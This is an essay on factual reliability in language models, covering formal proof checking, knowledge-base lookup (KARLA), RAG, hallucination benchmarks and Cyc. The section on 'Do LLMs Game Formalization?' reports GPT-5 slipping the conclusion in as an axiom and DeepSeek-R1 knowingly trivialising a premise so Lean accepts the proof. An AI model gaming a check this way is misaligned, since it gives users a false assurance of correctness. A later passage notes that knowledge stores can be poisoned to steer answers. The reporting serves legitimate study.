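A solver has to search for an answer from premises and a question, while Lean's kernel only checks a finished proof. In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The agents did the reasoning, and the checker made the result safe to rely on. Finding a proof doesn't require computer checking. OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts in October, and according to the Xena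 Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), only about 45 per cent came with code that a computer could check.

These results show that a strict external program can make an unreliable reasoner's output trustworthy. But the networks still did the hard part of the reasoning, so the results don't show that a language model can leave reasoning to a separate component.

Lean also can't check whether a formal theorem means what its author intended. A theorem about every university founded both before 1400 and after 1500 is easy to prove, whatever it states, because there are no such universities. Subtler differences can matter as much. OpenAI's proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) describes a proof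 of a different theorem, in which this happens without an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released that proof the same month. Lean could accept both proofs, but a reader has to look at the statement to know which theorem has been proved.

In mathematics, shared libraries of definitions reduce this risk, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. The risk is greater when a model formalises a problem in everyday language, because it has to invent the predicates and axioms. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to formalise and prove 303 logic problems in Lean. They found no systematic cheating when a model wrote everything in one pass. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof, even when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

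The researchers then split the task into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then had to prove the theorem without changing either. In 107 of 909 attempts, GPT-5 added an axiom at the second stage, usually the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages reveals these additions. DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the first stage. In one problem, it used a reading that made the premise identical to the conclusion, after writing in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and comparing the stages could not reveal the error because the axioms had not changed.

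Some wrong answers were not the model's fault. In the one-pass experiments, 124 checked proofs led to an answer that differed from the benchmark's, but another language model judged the translation faithful in 95 of these cases. A valid proof from faithful premises can't reach a false conclusion, so in those 95 cases either the benchmark or the judge was probably mistaken. Kim and colleagues found seven FOLIO problems whose premises contradicted each other. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a model could prove the conclusion of such a problem both true and false. The same could happen with a knowledge base that lists two founding years for Uppsala University and has a rule that each university has only one.

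## Are answers drawn from a separate store more reliable?

A system that takes its facts from a store gives reliable answers only if four things hold:

1. The store contains the fact, and the fact is correct.
2. The model asks for the right record.
3. The model reports what the store returns.
4. When the store returns nothing, the model says so.

Suppose s is the probability that the store is right, q the probability that the model then asks for the right record, and r the probability that it then reports the record correctly. The share of questions that the system answers correctly from the store is

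s · q · r

If an answer depends on three parts that each work 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the system will be right about 86 per cent of the time and fail on about one question in seven. A system designed to decline to answer when the store returns nothing turns some of these failures into refusals, which usually do less harm than false statements. That doesn't help when it retrieves the wrong record, because the lookup then appears to have worked.

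### How KARLA queries a knowledge base

In June 2026, Suchanek and Holzenberger, with François Crespin, tested the idea behind their white paper. *KARLA* describes how they trained LoRA adapters that teach existing Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to query a knowledge base while writing. They used YAGO, which has about 109 million general-knowledge facts, and PrimeKG, which has about 4 million facts about subjects such as diseases, drugs and proteins.

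Suppose the model is writing that the film director Giuseppe Tornatore was born in Bagheria:

1. The model writes ordinary text as far as "was born in".
2. It produces a relation token, a single token that stands for "birth place", and then the subject, "Giuseppe Tornatore", between two markers.
3. The program matches the subject to an entity in the knowledge base. A vector search finds ten candidates, and a small language model uses the surrounding text to pick one.
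4. The program inserts the value, "Bagheria", with a short description of it, and the model carries on from there.
5. If the knowledge base has no such fact, the program inserts a failure token instead, and the model completes the sentence from its weights.

The program also matches the names in the user's question before the model starts, and adds a description of each.

Each knowledge base has a fixed list of relations, 99 in YAGO and 18 in PrimeKG, and each relation has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist. When models wrote relations in words instead, up to 11 per cent of their queries on PopQA named a relation that YAGO lacks. However, adding a new relation takes more training, although adding new people or places does not.

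GPT-5 mini wrote the training text, about 37,000 paragraphs based on facts from YAGO and 10,000 based on facts from PrimeKG, with the queries marked. Each relation appeared at least 1,000 times. With 100 or fewer examples per relation, the models hardly ever produced a correct query. As in LMLM, the loss excludes the values that the store returns. But Qwen3 had already learned many facts in its original training, so excluding these values only avoids adding more. In 10 per cent of the queries, the researchers replaced the returned value with the failure token so that the models would learn to supply a value themselves.

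KARLA predicted new paragraphs of the same kind better than adapters trained on the same text without queries. Averaged over the four model sizes, its perplexity was 5.89 on YAGO and 3.28 on PrimeKG, compared with 7.03 and 4.15 for those adapters. KARLA did better even though the measure also counts how well it predicted its queries. With an empty knowledge base, its perplexity rose to 7.40 and 4.46, so the improvement came from the values in the knowledge base, not the format. The test favours KARLA, since the paragraphs consist largely of facts from the same knowledge base. On the same YAGO paragraphs without any queries, KARLA did clearly worse than the ordinary adapters.

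### Is the store right?

Tests of factual accuracy often can't detect errors in the store. The knowledge base YAGO takes most of its facts from Wikidata, and the PopQA test takes its questions from there too. If Wikidata gives the wrong birthplace for someone, a system that repeats it is marked correct.

*KARLA* reports no error rate for YAGO, but it prints the record for Slovakia, which contains errors. The record lists Poprad, a town in Slovakia, as a neighbour. It places the country in the First Czechoslovak Republic, which ended in 1938. It also names Eduard Heger, who left office in 2023, as the country's leader. One record is weak evidence about YAGO's other 49 million entities, but it does illustrate an advantage of the format, because anyone who knows the country can spot these mistakes and an editor could correct them quickly.

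### Does the model ask for the right record?

On the test paragraphs, KARLA's queries named the right subject more than 99 per cent of the time for YAGO and at least 97 per cent for PrimeKG. The relation was harder to choose, and matched the expected one in 87 to 91 per cent of YAGO queries and 95 to 98 per cent of PrimeKG queries. Some mismatches may be harmless, because more than one relation can fit a sentence.

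PopQA's questions about obscure subjects give a better idea of how often the whole process works:

| Qwen3 model | On its own | RAG with the subject's YAGO facts | KARLA | KARLA with an empty store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.4% | 54.5% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 22.3% | 55.0% | 79.0% | 21.1% |
| 4 billion | 23.4% | 56.2% | 80.9% | 24.7% |
| 8 billion | 27.3% | 58.7% | 80.6% | 27.2% |

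With a store, the smallest model scored more than 50 points higher than a model 13 times its size answering from memory. The scoring probably exaggerates the difference slightly, because it depends on matching the expected wording. KARLA copies that wording from the store, whereas a model answering from memory may phrase a correct answer differently. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found that forcing models to use a knowledge base's own wording raised their scores on questions from YAGO by 7 or 8 points. A similar gain here would close only a small part of the gap.

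KARLA's lead over RAG is harder to interpret because, although both systems drew on the same facts, only KARLA received descriptions of the people and things involved. Without the descriptions, KARLA's scores fell by 13 to 23 points, so they account for more than half of its lead at every size. A model apparently needs information about what kind of thing an unfamiliar name refers to before it can choose a sensible query.

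The researchers also made the questions easier by replacing ambiguous names with the titles of the matching Wikipedia articles. Skipping the second stage of entity matching changed the score by only about a point, but they expect that stage to matter much more for real users, who may ask about one of many people called John Smith. Most of the errors that Feldman and colleagues found in Co-LMLM also came from retrieving the wrong fact.

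Sometimes the store holds the needed fact, but the search returns something similar instead. *MemFail* (2026), a study of chat assistants that store notes about people, describes an assistant whose store records that Amara writes to a childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When the assistant is asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the search returns a vaguer note, that she writes "during certain visits to places". The model answers "maybe", but the correct answer is no. Better reasoning would not have fixed the error, because "maybe" is a reasonable answer given that note.

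Extra records seem to do much less harm than missing ones. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026), six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered 125 questions with 50 Wikidata facts in each prompt. Replacing about half of the facts with unrelated ones hardly affected accuracy, as long as the facts needed for the answer remained. Removing the needed facts eliminated most of the benefit of including facts in the prompt. At least at this scale, it is therefore safer for a system to return extra records than to risk leaving out a needed one.

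### Does the model report what it gets?

A returned fact can contradict what the model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from contradictions between two retrieved passages and from contradictions within the weights, which show up when a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question. Turning off the memory inside the network isn't simple, because although researchers have identified attention heads that favour the supplied text and others that favour memory, the same head can change which source it favours when the conflict changes slightly.

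The KARLA researchers created such conflicts on purpose. They chose 400 entities, from obscure to famous, and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for instance, received Slovakia's population, leader and founding date. They asked 1,072 questions whose correct answers came from the altered knowledge base. Without further training, KARLA gave the altered answer 96.1 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for RAG with the same facts in its prompt.

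| Popularity of the subject | KARLA | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Least popular quarter | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Second quarter | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Third quarter | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Most popular quarter | 95.6% | 77.8% |

RAG did worst on famous subjects, about which the model had learned the most. When asked what the inhabitants of Bulgaria are called, it answered "Bulgarians", though the prompt contained a word for Slovaks. For Bulgaria's founding date, it answered 1 January 1946, though the prompt gave 1 January 1993. Neither date is correct. With KARLA, the program inserts the value into the sentence, so the model cannot substitute its own. The researchers attribute most of KARLA's remaining errors to choosing the wrong relation or matching the wrong entity.

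Both systems in this comparison used the base version of Qwen3-4B, which is not trained to follow instructions, and the researchers note that RAG's score depends on the wording of the prompt. Other models follow supplied text more closely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed a single contradictory text in 94 to 100 per cent of cases, and that their confidence in their own answers made little difference. Models are most likely to follow text that is fluent and plausible. A record in which Bulgarians are called Slovaks is neither, which may explain why KARLA's RAG baseline did not follow it.

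*Task Matters* (2025) found that, on every task that required some knowledge, models did worse when they had to give an answer that contradicted their training. They also did worse when they had to answer from memory and the prompt contained a contradictory passage, so they were using the passage even when instructed not to. Together, these results suggest that models usually use the facts that RAG supplies, but no instruction fully separates those facts from what the models learned in training.

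Reducing what the model knows is another way to reduce these conflicts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained models on text in which a program had replaced names with placeholders such as PERSON184. A name keeps the same placeholder within a document but not across documents, so the model can learn that people are born in places, but not who was born where. Before the model answers a question, the program hides the names in the question and the sources, and it then restores them in the answer.

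Without sources, a model of this kind with 1.7 billion weights answered 2.1 per cent of the questions on one factual test, compared with 27.3 per cent for an ordinary model trained on the same text. When both could search Wikipedia, the order reversed:

| Test, with a search tool | Ordinary model: correct | Placeholder model: correct | Ordinary model: unsupported answers | Placeholder model: unsupported answers |
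|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2% | 44.9% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 55.8% | 61.7% | 18.7% | 11.4% |

The placeholder model searched more often and more often based its answers on what it found. This is some of the best evidence that keeping facts out of the weights makes a system more reliable, beyond the benefit of adding a store. The models were small, though, with at most 3 billion weights, and the researchers trained each one further on examples from every test. The hidden names also prevent the model from recalling anything about a person when it answers a question, so the training itself may account for only part of the effect.

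A model that reports its store faithfully also repeats the store's errors. KARLA repeated the altered records about Bulgaria 96 per cent of the time, and it couldn't distinguish an owner's corrections from an attacker's forgeries. In a related test, Canedo gave the commercial models a complete set of facts about a different subject and allowed them to use their own knowledge as well. Their F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.627 with the correct facts to 0.231. Most of that fall came from losing the correct facts, since the models scored 0.299 with no facts at all. Canedo warns that the models don't detect false facts, so anyone who can write to the knowledge base can steer the answers without leaving a trace in the prompt.

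### Correct citations in false sentences

*KARLA* marks every value that comes from the knowledge base, so a reader can check it against a specific fact. The paper describes this as a guarantee that neither ordinary models nor RAG can offer. The guarantee covers only the value, not the rest of the sentence.

Suppose a user asks where the composer of *Cinema Paradiso* was born. Ennio Morricone, who wrote the music, was born in Rome. A model that confuses him with the director, Giuseppe Tornatore, could look up Tornatore's birthplace and write, "Ennio Morricone, who composed the score, was born in Bagheria." "Bagheria" would be correctly marked as coming from the store, but it is Tornatore's birthplace. A similar error occurs if the model writes the right name and the entity matcher picks someone else with that name.

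An attentive reader who saw the whole triple, (Giuseppe Tornatore, birth place, Bagheria), could catch this mistake. A program could also compare the subjects of the triple and the sentence. But sentences also refer to people by pronouns, job titles and descriptions, so the program would have to interpret the sentence to identify its subject, and would probably need a language model to do so.

KARLA can also return a value that is true of the right person but is the wrong answer, because it picks one at random when a relation has several values. This works for a sentence saying that Elvis Presley won a Grammy Award, but not for a question about his last award.

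The text between the marked values is a larger problem, because the researchers told GPT-5 mini to enrich the training paragraphs with general knowledge and leave that knowledge unmarked. In their example about Tornatore, the birthplace and an award are marked, but a remark about early work in documentary television is not. KARLA learns to write the same way, which makes its biographies less accurate. On FactScore, Wikipedia supported only 53 to 59 per cent of their claims. RAG scored about the same, and was slightly ahead at three of the four model sizes.

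KARLA wrote longer biographies, though. With the 8-billion-weight model, its biographies averaged about 23 supported claims and 17 unsupported ones, compared with 18 and 13 for RAG. A reader could avoid many of the unsupported claims by trusting only the marked values, but few people read biographies that way.

### When the store has no answer

A lookup can fail because the fact is missing, the subject has no entry or the query makes no sense. The system can then refuse to answer or, as KARLA does, let the model answer from its weights and mark the result as unsourced.

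If a system refuses to answer when the store lacks a value, every value in its answers comes from the store, provided the system looks up every value. If it instead falls back on another source and marks the result, readers can tell which values came from the store but have no assurance about the rest. Neither policy guarantees that an answer is true, because the store may contain errors and the query may retrieve the wrong value.

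The value of falling back depends on how much the model remembers. KARLA's scores with an empty store give an estimate, because every answer in that test came from the weights. On PopQA, these answers were correct only 18 to 27 per cent of the time. Suppose the store has correct records for 80 of 100 questions, and the system retrieves and reports all of them correctly:

| Policy for the other 20 questions | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
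|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| Fall back, with memory right 25% of the time | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Fall back, with memory right 80% of the time | 96 | 4 | 0 |

For obscure subjects, falling back on the model's weights adds three wrong answers for each right one. It may be worth the risk for well-known subjects, particularly if the reader sees the mark on such answers. Falling back is less useful for a limited memory language model, because its training has kept most facts out of its weights.

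Instructions can make commercial models refuse to answer, at least when they have no facts. When Canedo gave models no facts and told them to use only the facts provided, their F1 score fell from 0.299 to 0.035, because they followed the instruction and declined questions they could have answered. Canedo stresses that this result does not describe the normal operation of a system that finds relevant facts.

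Refusing to answer is a bigger drawback when the store or the search has gaps. In a set of 43 of Canedo's questions, mostly harder ones, the supplied facts contained the answer to only 16. The models scored 0.270 on this set with the facts and 0.427 from memory. This suggests that a strict system with poor coverage can be less useful than the same model without a store. The instructions also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that the facts themselves did harm.

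Models without such strict instructions can also fail to refuse. *MemGuard* (2026) describes assistants that should say they don't know something about a user when their memory returns nothing, but some treat the question as one of general knowledge and others make up an answer. In one example, the model states that the user has two siblings after its search finds nothing.

A program can enforce refusal more strictly than an instruction can, by ending the answer whenever a lookup fails. But this works only when the model makes a lookup. KARLA doesn't prevent the model from writing a date without a query, and Co-LMLM also missed some lookups. A designer could reject any name, date or number that didn't come from the store, but a claim such as "rose to international prominence" would still get through because it contains none of these.

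KARLA's training may encourage guessing. After a failure token, it rewards the model for producing the missing value, whether or not the model ever learned it. It would be easy to train the model to answer in some of these cases that the knowledge base doesn't contain the value, but the researchers don't report trying this.

### Training ordinary models to admit ignorance

If the main problem is that models guess, developers could train them to guess less without moving facts into a separate store. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains that writing a valid answer is at least as hard as judging whether one is valid, because the writer has to avoid every invalid answer. A model that can't distinguish a true date from a false one will therefore sometimes write a false one, even if its training text contained no errors. But such errors aren't inevitable, since a model that always replied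 "I don't know" would make none.

Tests have often rewarded guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that evaluates models, points out that when a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, developers have a reason to train models to attempt every question. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that, when memory is full, storing every fact imprecisely produces more right answers than storing a few exactly.

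The company's own test, AA-Omniscience, does penalise wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version asks 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without tools, and another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

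hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false. The test can't distinguish a guess from a false claim that the model learned in training.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

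The published rates and scores imply roughly the following results per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Wrong, as a share of correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Of these three models, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most correct answers but also made the most false statements. Carbon gave more correct answers than Argon and guessed more often. A developer can apparently choose how readily a model guesses, and that choice can change quickly. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* gives a rate of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier Google model, on the first version of the test. The questions have changed since then, but probably not by enough to explain a fall from 88 to 4 per cent.

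This approach is a serious rival to separation. About 96 per cent of Argon's definite answers were right, without a separate store, an annotated corpus or entity matching. KARLA got about 80 per cent on PopQA with one of the largest public knowledge bases. The questions are different and KARLA's models are far smaller, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods. But Argon's result does show that a large model can keep its facts in its weights and still make few false statements, which weakens Suchanek and Holzenberger's claim that the problem is fundamental.

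Argon achieved its low rate by not fully answering about half of the questions. A separate store can supply the missing facts if someone has recorded them, but training a model to decline more often can't. Users also can't tell from a low rate which answers are wrong. Argon's correct and incorrect answers both come from its weights, so users have no source to check for either.

Correcting a mistake is also much harder in an ordinary model. In the test with altered facts, the KARLA researchers trained ordinary models directly on questions about the new facts. Even the larger models, which adapted faster, needed hundreds of training steps to approach acceptable accuracy, while KARLA used the new values as soon as the knowledge base changed. If an aircraft manufacturer replaces a screw, its assistant needs to name the new part and show where the information came from. An assistant that has learned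 to say "I don't know" is safer than one that names the old screw, but the mechanic still has to look up the part.

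## How is the store filled, and what is hard to put into it?

The mechanic can look up the new screw only if someone has recorded it. A manufacturer can copy its parts list from an existing database, but most of what people know isn't in any database. AI researchers in the 1980s called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The longest attempt to get past it is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984.

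### Writing down common sense

The expert-advice programs of the early 1980s failed on anything outside their speciality. Lenat blamed their lack of common sense and set out to supply it by hand. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the team planned to start by encoding the knowledge in 400 sample encyclopedia articles. It later decided that it mainly needed the knowledge such articles leave out because every reader already has it.

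*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) explains how the staff found this knowledge. They looked for sentences in which the writer relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. In a sentence about a horse entering a barn "while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn. Readers can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then made each statement as general as they could: animals have heads, a thing with a head has only one, and two animals don't share a head. Almost every statement holds only by default, so the staff could add exceptions later.

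Cyc first stored its knowledge in a form similar to triples. By the late 1980s, the team had switched to CycL, a language of higher-order logic that allows statements about other statements. For example, CycL can express that one government wants another to worry about a third, which a single triple cannot express.

By 1995, the Cyc project had taken about 100 person-years. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reports roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. By 2023, the project had taken 2,000 person-years and the store held tens of millions of statements, and people still checked each one before adding it.

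Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc could use this knowledge to answer whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has taken her first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
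4. People are happy when someone they love accomplishes something significant.
5. Happy people smile, so this person is probably smiling.

The result is a strong argument, not a proof, because people don't always love their children or smile when they are happy. Cyc can also find arguments on both sides of a question and prefer the more specific one. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak mainly Basque. Cyc would therefore conclude that Fred, a Spaniard from Vitoria, probably speaks Basque at home.

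General rules also greatly reduce the number of statements that staff have to enter. The staff would have needed on the order of 100 million statements to record facts such as "a moose is not a mouse" one by one for 10,000 kinds of living thing. Instead, they used the standard biological classification and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one group is part of the other.

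### Why Cyc did not become general

Lenat compared entering knowledge by hand to priming a pump. Once Cyc knew enough, it was supposed to learn by reading, and eventually by doing experiments. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the system was ready for commercial use. But Yuxi Liu (2025) concludes in *Obituary for Cyc* that the expected breakthrough never came, after about 30 million statements and $200 million. The rate of entry supports this conclusion. The team added about 10,000 statements per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 after that, and the rate should have risen far more if Cyc had started learning by reading.

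One obstacle to filling Cyc's store was getting it to read English. Turning an English sentence into CycL takes common sense, which Cyc was supposed to have, yet Lenat and Marcus concede that it often didn't understand language well enough and was worse at it than ChatGPT. Language models learned to handle sentences that require common sense from text alone. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, note that programs now do well on Winograd's pronoun puzzles without an explicit store of common sense.

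Speed was another obstacle. A general theorem prover could in principle have used everything in the store, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out. The team quietly switched it off around 2013. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, for tasks such as solving quadratic equations or balancing chemical equations. When it was too slow at a new task, the staff asked experts for their shortcuts and often wrote another reasoner. This need for new reasoners is strong evidence against Cyc as a route to general AI.

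Outsiders have had little chance to check what Cyc can do. Davis and Marcus (2015) found no published systematic evaluation of it, and Davis wrote a year later that people asked to name something interesting done with Cyc were largely unable to. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that other researchers may have ignored Cyc because it was closed. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram never managed to use it, but his *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) calls it "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for more than logic. The secrecy makes it hard to tell how much of Cyc's failure is due to writing knowledge by hand and how much to the way the company behind it worked.

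### What language models might take from Cyc

Marcus, one of the critics of 2015, wrote the 2023 paper with Lenat shortly before Lenat died. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. These include explaining an answer down to the source of each fact, revising conclusions when new information arrives, and distinguishing a failure to prove something from a proof that it is false. They argue that language models lacked most of these abilities and that Cyc had at least engineering solutions for them.

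Several proposals would combine Cyc with a language model. Cyc could check the model's statements, or generate millions of obvious truths for it to train on, such as that cats can breathe, which people rarely write down because everyone knows it. The language model could in turn translate English into CycL. Cyc can already turn CycL into stilted English, so it could produce pairs of English sentences and correct CycL translations for the model to learn from.

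An early test shows how much correction such translations might need. The Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's formal language. The question was whether "you" had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked convincing, but it had the date touching the object, left out "you", and got several relations wrong. Lenat and Marcus hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts more easily than it could translate English unaided.

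Their most concrete example of Cyc's value comes from medicine. Statistical analysis of patients' genomes had produced many unreliable links between mutations and diseases. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, such as a mutation that affects a protein and, ten steps later, weakens the bones. Some chains implied other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, which researchers could check in the patients' records. Starting from the statistical links narrowed Cyc's search.

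### Extracting facts from text

Today a language model can read documents and write the triples, as the Cornell group's annotator did to build LMLM's database. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. GPT-4o lists the entities in a text and, in a second step, the relations between them. A program combines the results from all the texts, and the model merges entries that mean the same thing.

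One test of coverage used 100 articles of about 1,000 words each. A language model wrote the articles and picked 15 facts from each, which people then checked. Each extraction program turned the articles into triples. For each fact, a search collected the most similar entries and their neighbours, and a language model judged whether the fact followed from these alone.

| Program | Facts recovered |
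|---|---|
| KGGen | 66% |
| GraphRAG (Microsoft, also uses a language model) | 48% |
| OpenIE (an older program without a large language model) | 30% |

Even the best program lost about 5 of the 15 facts in an average article. OpenIE often copied phrases without capturing their meaning, as in the triple (Cryptocurrencies, have taken financial world in, storm). The test doesn't penalise false triples, so it measures coverage and not accuracy. Its short, tidy articles are also probably easier to extract facts from than contracts or medical notes.

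Coverage is hard to measure on real documents because nobody has a complete list of the facts in them. *LKD-KGC* (2025) therefore counts the triples per document that a language model judges to be true. This can show that one program finds more than another, but not how many facts both miss. *SocraticKG* (2026) reports that a model asked directly for triples tends to capture what a text states outright but miss the logical connections, which leaves the store in disconnected pieces.

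Extraction also introduces errors, which accounted for every wrong answer in CPUNeSy's medical test.

Some programs now extract events as well as relations between things. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025) processed about 53 million passages from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and the web. It can link a bridge to its town, and also a flood to the bridge's collapse.

### When a language model is the source

Developers can also fill the store by querying a language model instead of using documents. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a knowledge base made this way from GPT-4.1. The program asked the model about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the entities in its answers, and so on for ten rounds. It collected 100 million triples for $14,136. By Liu's figures, a statement in Cyc cost nearly $7, almost 50,000 times as much as one of these triples, though Cyc's statements are mostly general rules and therefore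 harder to write.

In a sample of 1,000 triples, 75.5 per cent were true, 5 per cent plausible and 19.5 per cent false. A smaller human check also found 75 per cent true. At that rate, the whole knowledge base would contain nearly 20 million false triples. This is acceptable for its purpose, which is to study what GPT-4.1 has learned, but the knowledge base would be a poor source of facts for another system. It would be even worse as a check on GPT-4.1, because a falsehood the model had learned would appear in both its answer and the store.

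Extracting triples from documents is less circular, since a reader can compare each triple with its source. It becomes circular again if a language model wrote the document. A model used to judge the triples may also misread a sentence in the same way as the model that extracted them.

### Knowledge that does not fit into separate facts

Common sense is hard to store because there is so much of it. Davis and Marcus ask whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Each answer would fit in a triple, but nobody could list all such questions in advance. General rules cover many of them at once, but they have exceptions.

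Know-how is hard to put into the store because people often can't put it into words. Lenat and Marcus doubt that even English can convey how to use a can opener. A store can hold the instructions, but someone who has memorised them may still fail to open the can.

Vague claims have no clear boundary between true and false. Uppsala University is old for Sweden but young compared with the University of Bologna. Storing the founding year avoids the word "old", but many claims have no exact value behind them. Chaudhri and colleagues point out that doctors often rely on statistical associations and on observations that aren't established facts, and that existing reasoning programs don't let doctors set different levels of certainty.

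Other claims are true only in context. Chaudhri and colleagues mention drugs that make a gene more active in some circumstances and less active in others. A triple that records only that the drug activates the gene is wrong in some of those circumstances, and *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) warns that models may oversimplify such conditional relations. Designers can create an entry for each observation and attach the drug, the gene, the effect and the tissue to it as separate triples, but anyone who writes a query then has to know about this arrangement. Cyc instead assigns every statement to one of thousands of contexts, so it can list several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and none in the real world.

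Contexts also help with disputed claims. Christians hold that Jesus is the son of God, and Muslims deny it. Contexts let the store record what each group believes, without leaving out one view or creating a contradiction. They don't determine which view is correct when a user wants an answer.

A program needs a causal model, in addition to a collection of facts, to calculate the effects of a change. Lenat and Marcus give the rule that uncovered things outdoors get wet when it rains. A wet garden chair is therefore evidence of rain, but pouring water on the chair won't make it rain. A triple such as (rain, causes, wet chair) records the direction of the cause, but a program can't work out from it what happens if the chair is under a tree, or how wind and sun combine to dry it. Chaudhri and colleagues think the main difficulty is obtaining a causal model, since programs can work out many consequences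 once they have even part of one.

### What free text gains and loses

Free text is better than triples for vague, conditional and disputed claims, because a sentence can include qualifications. Text helps less with common sense, which people seldom write down, or with know-how. Text can describe a causal mechanism, but the language model then has to infer the consequences itself.

Text can't be queried as exactly as triples. With triples, one query can return every university founded before 1500 and count them. A text search returns the passages most similar to the question, so it may miss a university whose page says only "in the fifteenth century". Negation is even harder to handle. To find employees in cities with no public transport, a program has to check every city, but a vector search looks for passages about public transport, and passages that affirm and deny it often have similar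 vectors.

Chaudhri and colleagues recommend pairing each formal statement with its source and the context in which it applies. A program could then query the formal statement and a person could read the source, but the designers would have to keep both up to date.

### Keeping the store correct

Sources contradict each other, sometimes because one is wrong and sometimes because they describe different times or use different definitions. Cyc has a tool that alerts the staff when a new statement conflicts with an old one. The staff often find that both statements are true in different contexts, such as different years. A program can detect the conflict, but deciding what caused it usually takes knowledge of the subject.

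Many facts expire. For example, YAGO's entry for the leader of Slovakia is outdated. Start and end dates help if someone notices that a fact has ended. For facts that nobody checks, a store could lower the confidence assigned to them over time. In Lenat and Marcus's example, someone who owns a house today will probably still own it in two years, but is less likely to own it in twenty.

One thing can also have several names. Merging duplicates reduced GPTKB's relations from 936,000 to 381,000. KGGen uses one language model call to propose groups of names, such as "New York City" and "NYC", and another to check each group. It merged "vulnerabilities", "vulnerable" and "weaknesses", which makes searching easier but loses distinctions that might matter in a security report. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that KGGen sometimes merges too much and sometimes too little. It also converts all names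 to lower case, so it can't tell "Polish" from "polish" by spelling.

An index such as Co-LMLM's can also stop working when developers retrain the language model. Suppose the model represents Uppsala's founding date as (1, 0) and Copenhagen's as (0, 1), and the index stores both. After retraining, the model might use (0, 1) for Uppsala and (1, 0) for Copenhagen. It still distinguishes the two equally well, but a query about Uppsala now retrieves Copenhagen's date from the old index. Real changes are less neat, but they cause the same problem because training keeps a model's vectors consistent with each other, not with those of an earlier version. The owner can rebuild the index after each update, which takes considerable computation, or leave search to a separate model that never changes. The second option gives up the wordless queries that seem to account for much of Co-LMLM's accuracy.

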